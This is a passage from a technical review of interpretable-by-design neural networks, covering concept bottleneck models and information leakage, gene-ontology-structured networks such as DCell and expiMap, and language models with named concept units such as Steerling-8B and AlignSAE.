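Apart from leakage, which concerns the information a unit passes on, a unit may also draw its information from the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues checked this with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a unit. For "wing pattern", the map covered the whole bird, and for "leg colour" it missed the leg. This happened with both independent and joint training. The researchers concede that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks, so the maps are suggestive at best.

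*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports similar maps, in which the bird's eye affected predictions of many unrelated attributes. The networks also predicted attributes of body parts, such as the length of the bill, without needing those parts to be visible.

The labels probably explain part of this. The original attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the majority label. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings, even in a photograph that hides them. A network can match these labels by recognising a crow from its eye and outputting the usual attributes of crows. The "black wing" unit then represents whether the bird belongs to a species that usually has black wings, which is also what the labels record.

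Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested the same thing without saliency maps. If a picture shows an apple beside a bowl, covering the bowl shouldn't change the prediction for "has apple". They covered the region belonging to one concept and measured the average change in the prediction for another, which they call the masking score. They also ran a harsher test, changing the irrelevant pixels in whatever way altered the prediction most, and a milder one, comparing real images that share the concept but differ elsewhere. Many widely used models failed, some of them on data without any misleading correlation to learn. The researchers' explanation is that the networks can't always separate one concept from another.

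An ontology-structured network prevents this failure because genes outside DNA repair have no connection to the DNA repair unit. A designer can't restrict the inputs to a "black wing" unit in this way, because the wing's position varies from photograph to photograph. For a cell process, a designer could use both a mask and labels. The mask would restrict which genes the unit uses, and the labels would restrict what it computes from them.

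### When concepts that went together come apart

A unit that relies on a correlation will match its labels as long as the correlation holds. To test what happens when a correlation breaks, Koh and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, each species had its own kind of background, so robins, for example, might always appear against the sky. In the test images, the backgrounds were shuffled. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of the test images, compared with 48% to 50% for the concept bottleneck models.

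Labels helped here because each attribute belongs to many species and so appeared against many backgrounds. But the concept units were also less accurate than on ordinary photographs, getting about 7% of attributes wrong, roughly twice as many.

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a case where labels gave no such protection. All the odd digits were green in the training images, but the even digits were green in the test images. Every model failed to judge whether a digit was odd. The paper's new design, which connects concepts according to cause and effect, recovered to about 90% accuracy when a program supplied the correct digit. The other designs improved less because their later layers still linked colour to oddness. So even a perfectly accurate "digit" unit helps little if the output depends on "colour".

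Concept accuracy may not reveal the problem, even on new images. *Towards Robust Metrics* compares two networks, one trained on data with a false correlation and one trained on data without it. On clean test images, both predicted the concepts about equally well, but the network trained with the false correlation did worse at the task.

### What purer concepts cost

The simplest remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before f receives it. Crows and ravens then both get a 1 for "black wing", so the value no longer leaks which of the two birds it is. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this with concepts deliberately chosen to be useless for the task. A network with unrounded concepts was still highly accurate, and rounding lowered its accuracy to about 50%, as expected with useless concepts.

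Parisini and colleagues found leakage scores close to zero for such "hard" concepts on every dataset they tried. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, having found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a good deal of information about the images. A hard unit can also leak through its mistakes. If "black wing" were wrongly 0 for every raven, the error would identify ravens. Concepts that the network predicts almost perfectly leave little room for this kind of leakage, but not every concept is as easy to predict as wing colour.

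Rounding also discards the uncertainty expressed by the predicted probabilities. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) notes that hard (rounded) concepts reduce accuracy, and describes a compromise in which the program draws zeros and ones at random according to these probabilities and averages the resulting predictions.

Independent training prevents leakage by training f only on true labels, so f cannot learn to use the difference between 0.9 and 0.7. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, its error rate in identifying species was 24.0%, compared with 19.9% for joint training. Raising λ is a milder remedy. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero. When λ exceeded about 10, the networks either did worse at the task or leaked more.

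Designers can also penalise leakage directly. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that the usual design doesn't restrict what information a unit carries. It recommends the information bottleneck, a principle for keeping a unit's information about its concept and discarding the rest.

A hierarchy might also help. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) describes a network that reaches its answer through a series of decisions, each with its own few concepts. Suppose the concepts were random and so useful only for leakage. If a flat network needed 500 of them to stay accurate, a network with 20 decisions would need about 10,000. This is a sensible argument for spreading concepts out, but it assumes random concepts, and training can adapt concepts to the decision they serve. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) claims to remove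 all leakage with a two-level set of concepts. These are learned directly from the class label, though, so they may have the same weakness as the shared labels for crows.

All these remedies have the same limit. If the concepts leave out something the task requires, a network without leakage can't use it. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured the effect on accuracy with only 22 bird concepts. An independently trained network identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A network with 500 additional unlabelled units identified 73.3%, and its concept predictions were almost as good (mean AUC 93.7% against 93.9%).

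Extra units often ruin corrections, because f can work without using the named ones. Espinosa Zarlenga prevented this by also training the network to predict the right species after the true concepts have replaced the predicted ones. Corrections then worked better than in the independent network. The two networks also weighted the concepts similarly. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five most important units were the same in both, about the same as for two copies of the independent network (4.5).

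He calls leakage benign if the extra information stays in a separate component that corrections don't disturb. Parisini and colleagues regard leakage as a danger. They give the example of a network that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the biopsy concepts covers this, so the unit for "tumour grade" may end up encoding it. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change what the network computes about the spread.

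Both positions seem right about their own cases. The harm in the biopsy example comes from hiding extra information inside a named unit, and benign leakage keeps that information out of the named units. But the names then explain less of the prediction. In the bird network, much of the gain from 47.6% to 73.3% probably comes from units that have no name. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this and argues that a partial explanation is still useful, which is reasonable as long as nobody presents it as complete.

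### Labels and the four tests

Training each unit on labels for its concept helps most with tracking. It ties the unit's activation to the concept and fixes the activation's sign and scale, so a 1 means the same thing in every copy of the network. This is guaranteed only for images like those in the training set, and only for the concept as the labels define it. Labels help least with purity, because a unit's activation can match every label and still carry information about the species.

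Labels should also improve stability between training runs. Koh and colleagues' attribute errors hardly varied between random seeds. But two copies of a network could make the same concept predictions and still leak information differently. For a concept both birds share, one copy might output 0.7 for ravens and 0.9 for crows, and the other might do the reverse, with identical concept accuracy.

In the intervention test, correcting a concept is easy to mistake for changing the thing it represents. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. A network that is told a knee is swollen is right to predict more severe arthritis, because swollen knees are more often arthritic, but making a healthy knee swell would not give the patient arthritis. A concept bottleneck model can therefore respond perfectly to corrections and still wrongly predict what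 would happen if a biologist blocked a pathway.

Correcting a unit can improve a network's predictions even if the unit doesn't track its concept closely. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network without penalizing concept errors, but set 22 of its units to the true concept values during part of the training. Correcting those units improved the network's predictions. Without corrections, the units predicted their concepts with a mean AUC of only about 81%.

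The main obstacle for ontology-structured networks is a shortage of labels. Even the protein measurements that Kuenzi and colleagues used to check DrugCell give only a crude sum for each process. Training the units on those sums would probably make their names more accurate, but the sums are also the best independent evidence for checking the names. Researchers would need to keep some cell lines out of training for that check.

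## What happens when the ontology is incomplete or wrong?

If the ontology contains a false link, training can make its weight small. Nordenstorm and colleagues found that false links ended up weaker than recorded ones in seven of nine conditions. Training can't add a missing link, because the mask holds its weight at zero.

Genes without any annotation cannot be connected to a term, so designers usually drop them. Lieftinck, for example, restricted GONNECT to genes with at least one annotated biological process. Many inputs can lack a link. *Deep GONet* has 54,675 inputs, but the Gene Ontology supplies only 43,504 links from them to the lowest layer of terms. Each link connects only one input, so at least 11,171 inputs (a fifth) have none, and a strict mask would keep them from influencing the prediction.

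A missing concept is harder to notice, because its genes may still be in the network, assigned to other concepts. The kiosk owner's network had no unit for school holidays, so the "temperature" unit carried that signal. Similarly, when Mahinpei and colleagues left one of three relevant properties out of a concept bottleneck model, the units for the other two came to carry information about it.

### One missing link

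In the example with four genes, let the units only add up their inputs, and let each deletion cost one unit of growth. Gene 3 belongs to both pathways, but suppose it slows growth only by damaging pathway B, and that curators have recorded it only under pathway A. Apart from the scale of the units, training then has just one way to fit the data:

A = g₁ + g₂ + g₃

B = g₄

growth lost = A + B

The predictions are right for all 16 possible strains. But when gene 3 is missing, A is 1 and B is 0, even though the damage is in pathway B. Both names are therefore misleading, and this can't be detected from the growth data.

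The gap does show up if the genes interact. Suppose genes 1 and 2 have no effect, and genes 3 and 4 can replace each other, so that growth falls by 1 only when both are missing. No pathway unit receives both gene 3 and gene 4. If the four combinations of these genes are equally common, the network's best predictions are a loss of −0.25 when neither is missing, 0.25 when one is missing and 0.75 when both are missing. The true losses are 0, 0 and 1.

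Adding the missing link from gene 3 to pathway B removes this error, provided B can stay at zero until both genes are gone. But adding a false link from gene 4 to pathway A removes it equally well, because unit A can then detect the double deletion instead. Growth data can therefore show that some link is missing, but not which one. This ambiguity limits every remedy that lets training add links.

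### Extra genes and new programmes in expiMap

*Biologically informed deep learning to query gene programs in single-cell atlases* (Lotfollahi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2023) introduced expiMap, an autoencoder for the gene activity of single cells. Like VEGA, it has one number for each gene set, and the paper calls these sets gene programmes. Unlike in VEGA, a programme can also help to reconstruct genes outside its set, but training penalises the absolute size of each outside weight. This penalty pushes every outside weight towards zero equally hard, whatever its size, so most outside genes end up with a weight of zero and only those that clearly improve the reconstruction remain.

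Another penalty switches off whole programmes that are redundant or don't help the reconstruction. The process that a switched-off programme represents may still be active in the cells, since another programme with overlapping genes may have replaced it in the model.

Extra genes can't make up for a process that has no programme, so expiMap can also add units when a user brings in new data. It freezes the weights it learned from a reference collection of cells and trains only the new units. Some of these start from a known gene list. Others start without one, and training pushes them to be statistically independent of the existing programmes. Because of the freezing, new data can't change what the old units compute, so their names stay as accurate as they were. The independence rule is riskier. Two real processes often rise and fall together, so a new unit may represent its process badly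 if it has to be independent of a related programme.

Lotfollahi and colleagues tested this by deliberately removing knowledge. They removed B cells (the immune cells that make antibodies) from the reference data, and also removed two B-cell programmes and the programmes for interferon, a protein that triggers defences against viruses. They then added data that contained B cells and interferon-treated cells, and gave the network four new units. One started from the gene list for B-cell receptor signalling, and the other three had no list.

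The B-cell unit ended up with 84 active genes. Of these, 66 came from its list, 9 were other genes typical of B cells, and 9 were neither. One free unit separated treated from untreated cells. Three related gene lists, including the one for interferon signalling, each contained between 50% and 84% of the unit's 50 most influential genes. Another free unit distinguished myeloid cells, a different branch of the immune system, and shared at most 24% of its top genes with any existing programme. The third was inactive for most of training and then began to respond to dendritic cells.

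Recovering a deliberately hidden interferon signal is good evidence that the method can fill a gap, but filling gaps can also make a unit's name less accurate. More than a fifth of the B-cell unit's genes lie outside the pathway it is named after. Genes typical of B cells help to identify a B cell, which is not the same as measuring how active receptor signalling is in that cell. The free units had no names until the researchers compared their genes with known lists, and Lotfollahi and colleagues acknowledge that validating such units at the level of genes takes expert knowledge of each biological system. The researchers also knew which signal they had hidden, whereas a biologist studying a new disease wouldn't know what to look for or how many units to add. The user sets this number in scArches' *Advanced tutorial for query to reference mapping using expiMap*.

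The effect on accuracy is harder to isolate. When Lotfollahi and colleagues removed the five programmes that best separated treated from untreated cells and retrained the network, it wrongly mixed the two groups, so a missing concept can damage the output as well as the names. With its programmes intact, expiMap scored 0.68 for merging untreated cells from lupus patients in the new data with the healthy reference cells. scVI, a method without named units, scored 0.47. But this compares two whole methods, so it doesn't show how much the extra genes contributed.

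### Soft links between terms

expiMap has only one layer of programmes. Lieftinck extended the idea to a hierarchy in GONNECT-SL, a version of GONNECT with "soft links", which can connect any two units in neighbouring layers whether or not the Gene Ontology relates them. Training reduces

reconstruction error + α × (average absolute weight of the soft links)

and leaves the ontology's own links unpenalised. With α at 0 this is an ordinary fully connected network, and with a very large α it is the original GONNECT. Lieftinck set α to 1,000, which left 174 soft links with a weight above 0.01 in size, or 0.005% of those available.

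GONNECT-SL had the lowest reconstruction error of all the versions tested, including the fully connected network. Soft links helped most when the ontology was in the decoder. Since a fully connected network could have learned the same weights, the advantage presumably comes from the penalty or from the ontology's links. Adding soft links to the shuffled version of GONNECT would help distinguish these two explanations.

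The figure of 174 may also understate how far the network departs from the ontology. Lieftinck reports that 96% of the soft links had weights below 0.001. The remaining 4% of the roughly 3.5 million soft links is still about 140,000 links, compared with roughly 10,000 trainable weights from the ontology. Each one is weak, but together they could carry a lot of information. Setting every soft link below 0.01 to zero and measuring the error again would show whether they do.

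The ten strongest soft links from genes all led to one unit, named after ERAD, the process by which cells destroy badly folded proteins. In the ontology, curators had placed only one gene from the dataset under ERAD. After training, the unit combined that gene with at least ten others and passed the result on through further soft links. Some of the added genes fit the unit's name, such as one involved in the response to unfolded proteins, but others relate to cholesterol transport, insulin sensitivity or the formation of fibrils.

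Lieftinck asks whether this concentration has a biological reason or is just how such networks behave. The second seems more likely, because a unit with one input has little information of its own to represent, so training can use it for whatever the other units don't represent. The main hub in the decoder also started with only four links. The apparent gap in the ontology may come from Lieftinck's selection of genes and not from how little biologists know about ERAD. He kept only 1,000 of 17,491 usable genes, which may have left the ERAD unit nearly empty. Repeating the training with a different 1,000 genes would show whether the hub stays with ERAD or moves to another unit with few inputs.

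One soft link has better support. Training connected "tissue development" with a term for a change in cell type that is important in embryos. The Gene Ontology relates these terms, but Lieftinck's processing had removed the relation, so the network recovered a link it had not been given. This test was accidental, and a single case gives no success rate. A deliberate test could hide 100 known links and count how many training recovers. If training opened 174 links at random, it would recover 0.005 of the hidden ones on average, so even three or four recoveries would be strong evidence that soft links reflect real biology.

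### Hierarchies inferred from data

A designer can also replace the curated ontology with one built from data. CliXO, which Ma and colleagues used for an alternative DCell hierarchy, starts with an experiment-based similarity score for every pair of genes. It connects the most similar pairs first, then gradually lowers the similarity required for a connection. Whenever all the genes in a group are connected to each other and no other gene is connected to all of them, the group becomes a term. If genes 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.9, they form a term early. If gene 3 has a similarity of 0.7 to both, all three later form a broader term, with the first term beneath it. A gene can belong to several groups, so the hierarchy allows several parents, as the Gene Ontology does.

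The algorithm works well when the similarities are good. Given similarities calculated from the Gene Ontology itself, it rebuilt the ontology with more than 99% precision and recall. With real yeast data, both fell to about 30%, so roughly 70% of the terms it inferred matched nothing in the Gene Ontology, and it missed about 70% of the curated terms. Some of the unmatched terms may be undiscovered biology and others noise.

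Accuracy doesn't help much in choosing between the hierarchies. The ontotype, DCell's forerunner, predicted growth about as well when its developers replaced the Gene Ontology with NeXO, an earlier hierarchy inferred from data, even though NeXO recovers only about 40% of the Gene Ontology's terms. Both hierarchies evidently group genes in useful ways, because a randomised ontology had ruined the ontotype's predictions. But since two substantially different sets of concepts can predict equally well, good predictions don't show that either set matches how the cell is organised.

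The drawback of an inferred hierarchy is that its terms have no names. In a later paper, Yu and colleagues describe ontology alignment, which matches inferred terms to curated ones. A matched term can be given the curated term's name, but that name describes the genes beneath the unit, not what the unit learns to compute. Yu and colleagues present inferred hierarchies as an unbiased complement to curated ones. These hierarchies avoid curators' preferences, but they still depend on which experiments biologists have run.

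### Unlabelled units beside the named ones

The simplest remedy is a side channel, a group of ordinary units that receives every input and contributes to the output alongside the named units. It can use unannotated genes and combinations that the mask blocks, without adding any genes to the named units.

However, a side channel can leave the pathway units unused. If the predicted loss of growth is A + B + S, and the side channel S can depend on all four genes, training can fit the data perfectly with A and B at zero. Without S, some of the predicted loss of growth has to go through unit A, because some genes belong only to pathway A.

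The gain in accuracy can be large. It was about 26 percentage points in Espinosa Zarlenga's bird experiment. But his method for keeping the named units in use requires concept labels, which most cell processes lack.

A designer without labels could train the named units first and then train the side channel only on the remaining error. This keeps the named units in use, but their names can still be wrong. In the example with the missing link, unit A would learn the whole effect of gene 3 before the side channel started training.

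Researchers can at least measure how much the network uses the named units by fixing them all at their average values and recording how much accuracy falls, then doing the same with the side channel. If accuracy drops from 90% to 88% with the named units fixed, but to 60% with the side channel fixed, the named units explain very little of the prediction. If accuracy hardly drops in either case, both parts carry the same signal, and the network needs only one of them.

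### Well-studied genes and new releases

An ontology's gaps are systematic because curators work from published papers, so heavily studied processes get more terms and annotations. According to Gable and colleagues, who compared annotation systems, Maertens and colleagues found systematic biases in the Gene Ontology's biological processes. They also found that most genes associated with clinical outcomes in cancer are understudied.

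In a network that predicts such outcomes, many of the relevant genes may therefore have few links or none. The effects of an understudied gene will then tend to appear under the name of a well-studied process whose genes behave similarly. Well-connected units also get inflated importance scores for reasons unrelated to the data, so a biologist who follows the ranking may end up back at processes that are already well known. Soft links don't necessarily correct this. Many of the active ones in GONNECT-SL involved cancer-related terms, and Lieftinck suspects that training on tumours biased the network towards adding links in that area.

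A link can also be correct in general but wrong for the cells being studied. One gene may serve several processes in different tissues, but an ordinary mask includes all of its links at once. That is how a unit for placenta development came to score highly for a cancer drug in DrugCell. A designer could remove terms that can't apply to the tissue being studied but keep the link in the database, because the gene does have that role in the placenta.

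Even correcting an ontology can change what existing units mean. If a new release adds the missing link from gene 3 to pathway B, the genes under pathway A stay the same, but training can now divide gene 3's effect between the two units. With a penalty on squared weights and the output weights fixed at 1, training would send half of that effect through each unit, so unit A would change from g₁ + g₂ + g₃ to g₁ + g₂ + 0.5g₃. A biologist who checked only pathway A's entry for changes would miss the change in unit A.

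Changes of this kind are probably common, given that the Gene Ontology's editors withdrew about a tenth of its terms in less than three years. Selby and colleagues ask whether the interpretations of visible networks are robust to design decisions and reproducible across studies. The DCell and ontotype experiments with inferred hierarchies don't answer this question, because they compare predictions, not the activations of units with the same name.

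To test this directly, researchers could build networks from two releases of the same database and train several replicates of each on the same data. For every term that has the same genes in both releases, they could correlate the unit's activations across releases, ignoring the sign, and compare the result with the correlation between replicates built from the same release. If replicates from the same release correlate at 0.9 and networks from different releases at 0.5, the unit's meaning depends on edits made elsewhere in the database.

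## Can a language model be built around predefined concepts?

A language model learns by predicting hidden or upcoming tokens, which are words or pieces of words. DCell could copy its wiring from the Gene Ontology because curators had already recorded which genes take part in which processes. There is no comparable agreed hierarchy of everything people write about, and the concept a word belongs to depends on the sentence. "Bank" may concern money or a river, so a mask would have to link the word to both concepts, and the links alone wouldn't show which one applies.

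Designers have attached named units to an ordinary language model and trained those units on labels, as in a concept bottleneck model. People can't label billions of passages, so the labels usually come from another model. Even that can be impractical. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* that asking a language model about 476 concepts in each of 560,000 texts would take 266,560,000 requests.

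### Concept labels that contain the answer

Sun and colleagues found a cheaper way to build text classifiers with named units. ChatGPT proposed concepts for each class in four datasets, producing between 208 and 476 concepts per dataset. A small model then converted each text and each concept into a list of numbers, and the similarity between the two lists became the text's score for that concept.

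Some of these scores were wrong, so the researchers set a score to zero whenever ChatGPT had proposed the concept for a class other than the text's own. For example, if ChatGPT proposed "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews, a positive review would get a zero for "overpriced" even if the reviewer complained about the bill.

This correction raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average and brought it within one point of an ordinary fine-tuned model on all four datasets. But it also adds information about the correct answer to the concept labels. A unit can then match its labels partly by detecting that a review is negative, much as Koh and colleagues' "black wing" unit could match its labels by detecting a crow. The accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the units represent the concepts they are named after.

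All of the classifier's output passes through the named units. Sun and colleagues asked people to rate how well the units' names fitted the texts that activated them most. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for a rival method. The researchers also switched off the "overpriced" unit, which changed the classifier's prediction from negative to positive for 2,726 reviews. A separate model found a complaint about price in 2,162 of these reviews (79%). It may have missed some complaints in the other 564, but given how the labels were made, the unit probably also responds to other signs of a bad review.

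### Accurate units that the output ignores

Generating text takes far more concepts than sorting reviews, so Sun and colleagues added a side channel of unnamed units alongside the named ones in Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters (trainable numbers). The named units stand for the datasets' categories, such as world, sport, business and technology in a collection of news. To keep the side channel from making the named units redundant, they trained a classifier to predict the category from the side channel, and trained the side channel to make those predictions uninformative.

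They then set one named unit to 100 and the others to 0, generated text, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen category. The table compares networks with and without the extra training of the side channel.

| Dataset | Concept accuracy, with | Concept accuracy, without | Steering success, with | Steering success, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 96.4% | 96.8% | 82% | 57% |
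| Yelp (business reviews) | 98.6% | 98.3% | 95% | 69% |
| AGnews (news) | 94.4% | 94.2% | 85% | 52% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia) | 99.2% | 99.3% | 76% | 21% |

The named units recognised the categories equally well in both networks, but they influenced the text much less in the one without the extra training. A unit can therefore track its concept accurately and still have little effect on the output. The main results don't include the share of each prediction that passes through the named units, so even the network with the extra training may rely heavily on its side channel.

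Sun and colleagues measured the quality of the generated text by its perplexity, which is higher when another language model predicts the text less well. Their model did worse than an ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3 on Yelp (13.0 against 6.6) but better on DBpedia (37.6 against 41.5). They consider small differences harmless because incoherent text can reach about 500.

*Concept Layers* (2025) criticises these networks for being tied to one task and relying on an external model for their concepts. The first criticism is especially fair for the text generator, because its four news categories cover far less than an ontology of language would.

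### How Steerling-8B got 33,732 labels

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable language models, tried something much broader with Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the company made its concepts:

1. A language model read 44 million short passages and described each with free-form tags, producing about 14 million different tags.
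2. A program sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. A language model named the rest, and the program merged near-duplicates.
3. A smaller model learned to assign the resulting concepts to new passages, and labelled about 11 billion of them.

The final list has 33,732 labels. About 33,606 describe content, and the others cover tone, references to demographic groups and topics relevant to safety. Guide Labs also placed the concepts in the Library of Congress Classification, a hierarchy for arranging books, to organise and evaluate them. This hierarchy doesn't determine any connections in the network.

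The labels are noisy. When a language model rated the relevance of the smaller model's labels on new passages, the average was 2.94 out of 5. Li and Huai (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* that earlier methods ignored the uncertainty of machine-made labels, and they propose estimating it and using it in training.

Madsen and colleagues also tested the names by showing annotators the words most typical of a concept's passages, along with several candidate names. The machine-made names scored 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people scored 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts scored 2.72 or less. This is good evidence that the names are sensible, though it covers only 34 concepts. The experiment doesn't test the trained units, because the words came from the labelled passages, not from anything Steerling-8B had computed.

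The labels also leave open which words a unit should respond to. Each label applies to a whole passage, typically of 150 tokens or more, and training combines a unit's activations over the hidden tokens in it:

probability that the concept occurs = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…

where k₁ is the activation at the first hidden token, and so on. If "sport" has an activation of 0.5 at two tokens and 0 at the rest, the result is 0.75, whichever two tokens they are. In passages about football clubs' debts, the "sport" unit could respond to the financial words and still match its label.

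### An exact sum with a flexible remainder

In an ordinary language model, the last hidden layer produces a list of numbers, h, from which the model calculates a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B splits this list into three parts:

h = named part + unnamed part + remainder

Each named concept has an activation and a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as h. The named part is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its concept's activation. The unnamed part is built the same way from a much larger set of unlabeled concepts. Because the final calculation is linear, each part's contribution to a token's score can be computed exactly.

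This exactness is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the remainder is defined as whatever is left of h after subtracting the other two parts. Suppose the token "goal" has a score of 5, with 2 from the named part, 2 from the unnamed part and 1 from the remainder. If the named units were badly wrong and contributed −3, the remainder would rise to 6 and the score would still be 5.

A short forum post, *Steerling-8B*, raises the concern that the labelled concepts may have no causal effect on the model's decisions. Setting a named unit by hand changes the output by a known amount if the other two parts stay fixed. But using h directly, without the split, would leave every normal prediction unchanged. Training gives the named part a real role by randomly dropping the remainder and sometimes replacing the predicted concepts with the labelled ones, so the model has to learn to use the concepts.

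Madsen and colleagues measure how much of the output depends on concepts as

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

In the example this is 4/5, or 0.8, although the named units supply only 2/5. The measure would still be 0.8 if the named units supplied nothing and the unnamed units supplied 4, so it can't show how much passes through the named units alone. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* goes too far in claiming that the design "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". People have to work out afterwards what the unnamed units mean. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), the company reports finding some that respond to British spelling or to "you" in six languages.

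### What Steerling-8B costs, and how Guide Labs steers it

All the performance figures for Steerling-8B come from its developer. Madsen and colleagues report average benchmark scores within about 10% of those of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the concepts themselves affect performance. In a better test, they trained a series of smaller models with and without concept units, over a thousandfold range of computation. They found that the concept units reduced performance slightly, and that the reduction didn't grow with scale.

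To steer the model towards a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's direction to the hidden layers before the split. To suppress a concept, it subtracts the direction there and lowers the scores of tokens associated with the concept. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), the company uses suppression to steer the model away from giving instructions for making explosives.

Successful steering shows that a unit's direction promotes the right words, but it doesn't test the unit's activation, the number someone would read to see whether the model had detected the concept. A unit's direction could reliably promote words related to explosives even if the unit fails to activate when explosives come up in a text.

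### Reserving features for an ontology

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a trained network's activations using a few active features out of many. These features normally have no names in advance. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) reserved some of them, called slots, for concepts chosen beforehand.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on invented biographies of 1,000 people. The six concepts were relations such as birth date, employer and university. Each question came from a template written for one relation, so its label was known exactly. The autoencoder had six slots and 10,000 free features. It first learned to reconstruct GPT-2's activations. Further training rewarded it for giving the right slot the highest activation and for keeping the slots uncorrelated with the free features.

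In the seventh of GPT-2's twelve layers, the right slot was highest for every test question with familiar wording and for 91.2% of those with unfamiliar wording. The researchers then tried to change GPT-2's answers, for example by strengthening the "university" slot on a question about someone's birth date and checking whether GPT-2 named that person's university instead. These swaps succeeded 84.7% of the time in the detailed results, although the abstract gives 94.8%. Without the penalty on correlations with the free features, the right slot was still highest for 68.9% of questions with unfamiliar wording, but only 4.6% of swaps succeeded.

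One part of the training works against purity by rewarding each slot for predicting the first token of the answer. The "university" slot therefore has to encode which university it is as well as what the question is about. If the slot's name refers only to the type of question, this is deliberate leakage. Yang and colleagues see it as an advantage because the slot then carries the fact itself.

The method did much worse on questions that combine two relations, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" With 20 relations, the right slot was highest at every step, but at most 7.86% of swaps succeeded. In a test with 91 relations from a public database, the right slot was highest for 75.7% of questions with unfamiliar wording or people.

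AlignSAE leaves GPT-2's weights unchanged, so reading the slots doesn't reduce the model's performance, but GPT-2's normal output also doesn't pass through them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the close match between slots and concepts comes from how the slots were trained and may not reflect how GPT-2 organises information. Their "ontology" is a flat list. *TaxoSAE* (2026) adds a hierarchy by arranging slots in levels and penalising the network when a narrow concept is active without the broader one above it. This is closer to the Gene Ontology, although the hierarchy affects the slots through a penalty instead of fixed connections.

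### Retraining, shuffled labels and leakage

Neither Sun and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues compare replicate networks, shuffled concept labels or leakage scores in their main experiments. The four interpretability measures that Madsen and colleagues define for Steerling-8B don't test these things either. The measures cover agreement with the machine-made labels, overlap between the named and unnamed parts, the share of the output that comes from outside the remainder, and whether each concept's direction promotes fitting words.

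Madsen and colleagues argue that their design avoids the instability of explanations made after training, because every training run uses the same list of concepts. The list keeps the units' names the same, but only repeated training runs could show whether the "sports" unit has the same activations each time. They recognise the danger of leakage, and give the example of a "sports" unit that also encodes gender. Feeding in the labelled concepts during training reduces the incentive for leakage, but they do this less often as training goes on, and the model can then improve its text predictions by encoding extra information in the units again.

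Yang and colleagues come closest to measuring purity. They calculated how much more information a concept's own slot carries about it than the next most informative slot. The average was 0.173 for six relations and 0.035 for twenty, out of a maximum of 1. Other slots can evidently carry much of the same information even when the right slot is the highest every time.

A useful control would be to retrain Steerling-8B with the concept labels shuffled among its training passages. If the retrained model predicted text as well and its remainder was as small, neither result would be evidence that the original model's concepts have their intended meanings. Outsiders would struggle to run this test because the Guide Labs software release doesn't include training code. They could still look for leakage in the released model, for instance by trying to predict an author's gender from the "sport" unit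 in passages that are all about sport.

These tests would be easier to run on a small model, but the results might not carry over to the largest ones. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes Steerling-8B as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so an exact comparison isn't possible. Madsen and colleagues estimate that the concept units, which make up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, would make up less than 1% at the scale of leading models. Even if the units didn't grow, their share would fall below 1% only in a model with more than 32 billion parameters, more than four times the size of Steerling-8B.

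## Are named units more trustworthy than features found after training?

Most neural networks have no named units, so researchers who want to know what such a network computes have to look for meaning after training, which is called post-hoc interpretability. They then name what they find inside the network, and the same four tests (tracking, purity, stability and intervention) apply to these names as to those in an ontology-structured network.

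### Four ways to study a finished network

Attribution methods such as DeepLIFT and SHAP divide a prediction among the inputs. The inputs already have known meanings, so attribution doesn't show what anything inside the network means. Biologists often add pathway enrichment, which checks whether the highest-scoring genes include more members of some process than expected by chance. The resulting process name describes a list of genes, not a hidden unit.

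A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a concept from a network's activations. For example, a researcher can record a language model's activations on film reviews, train a probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and test it on new reviews. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about sentiment, but the language model may never use that information.

A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts. If h is the list of activations in one layer, the autoencoder rebuilds it as

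h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where each z is the activation of one feature and each d is that feature's direction, a list of numbers as long as h. There may be tens of thousands of features, of which only a few are active at a time. After training, a person, or more often another language model, reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description such as "percent symbols".

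In an intervention, a researcher changes the activations and watches the output. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a test called RAVEL, which copies some of the feature values for "Tokyo" into a sentence about Paris. The edit succeeds if the language model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

### Plausible findings in random networks

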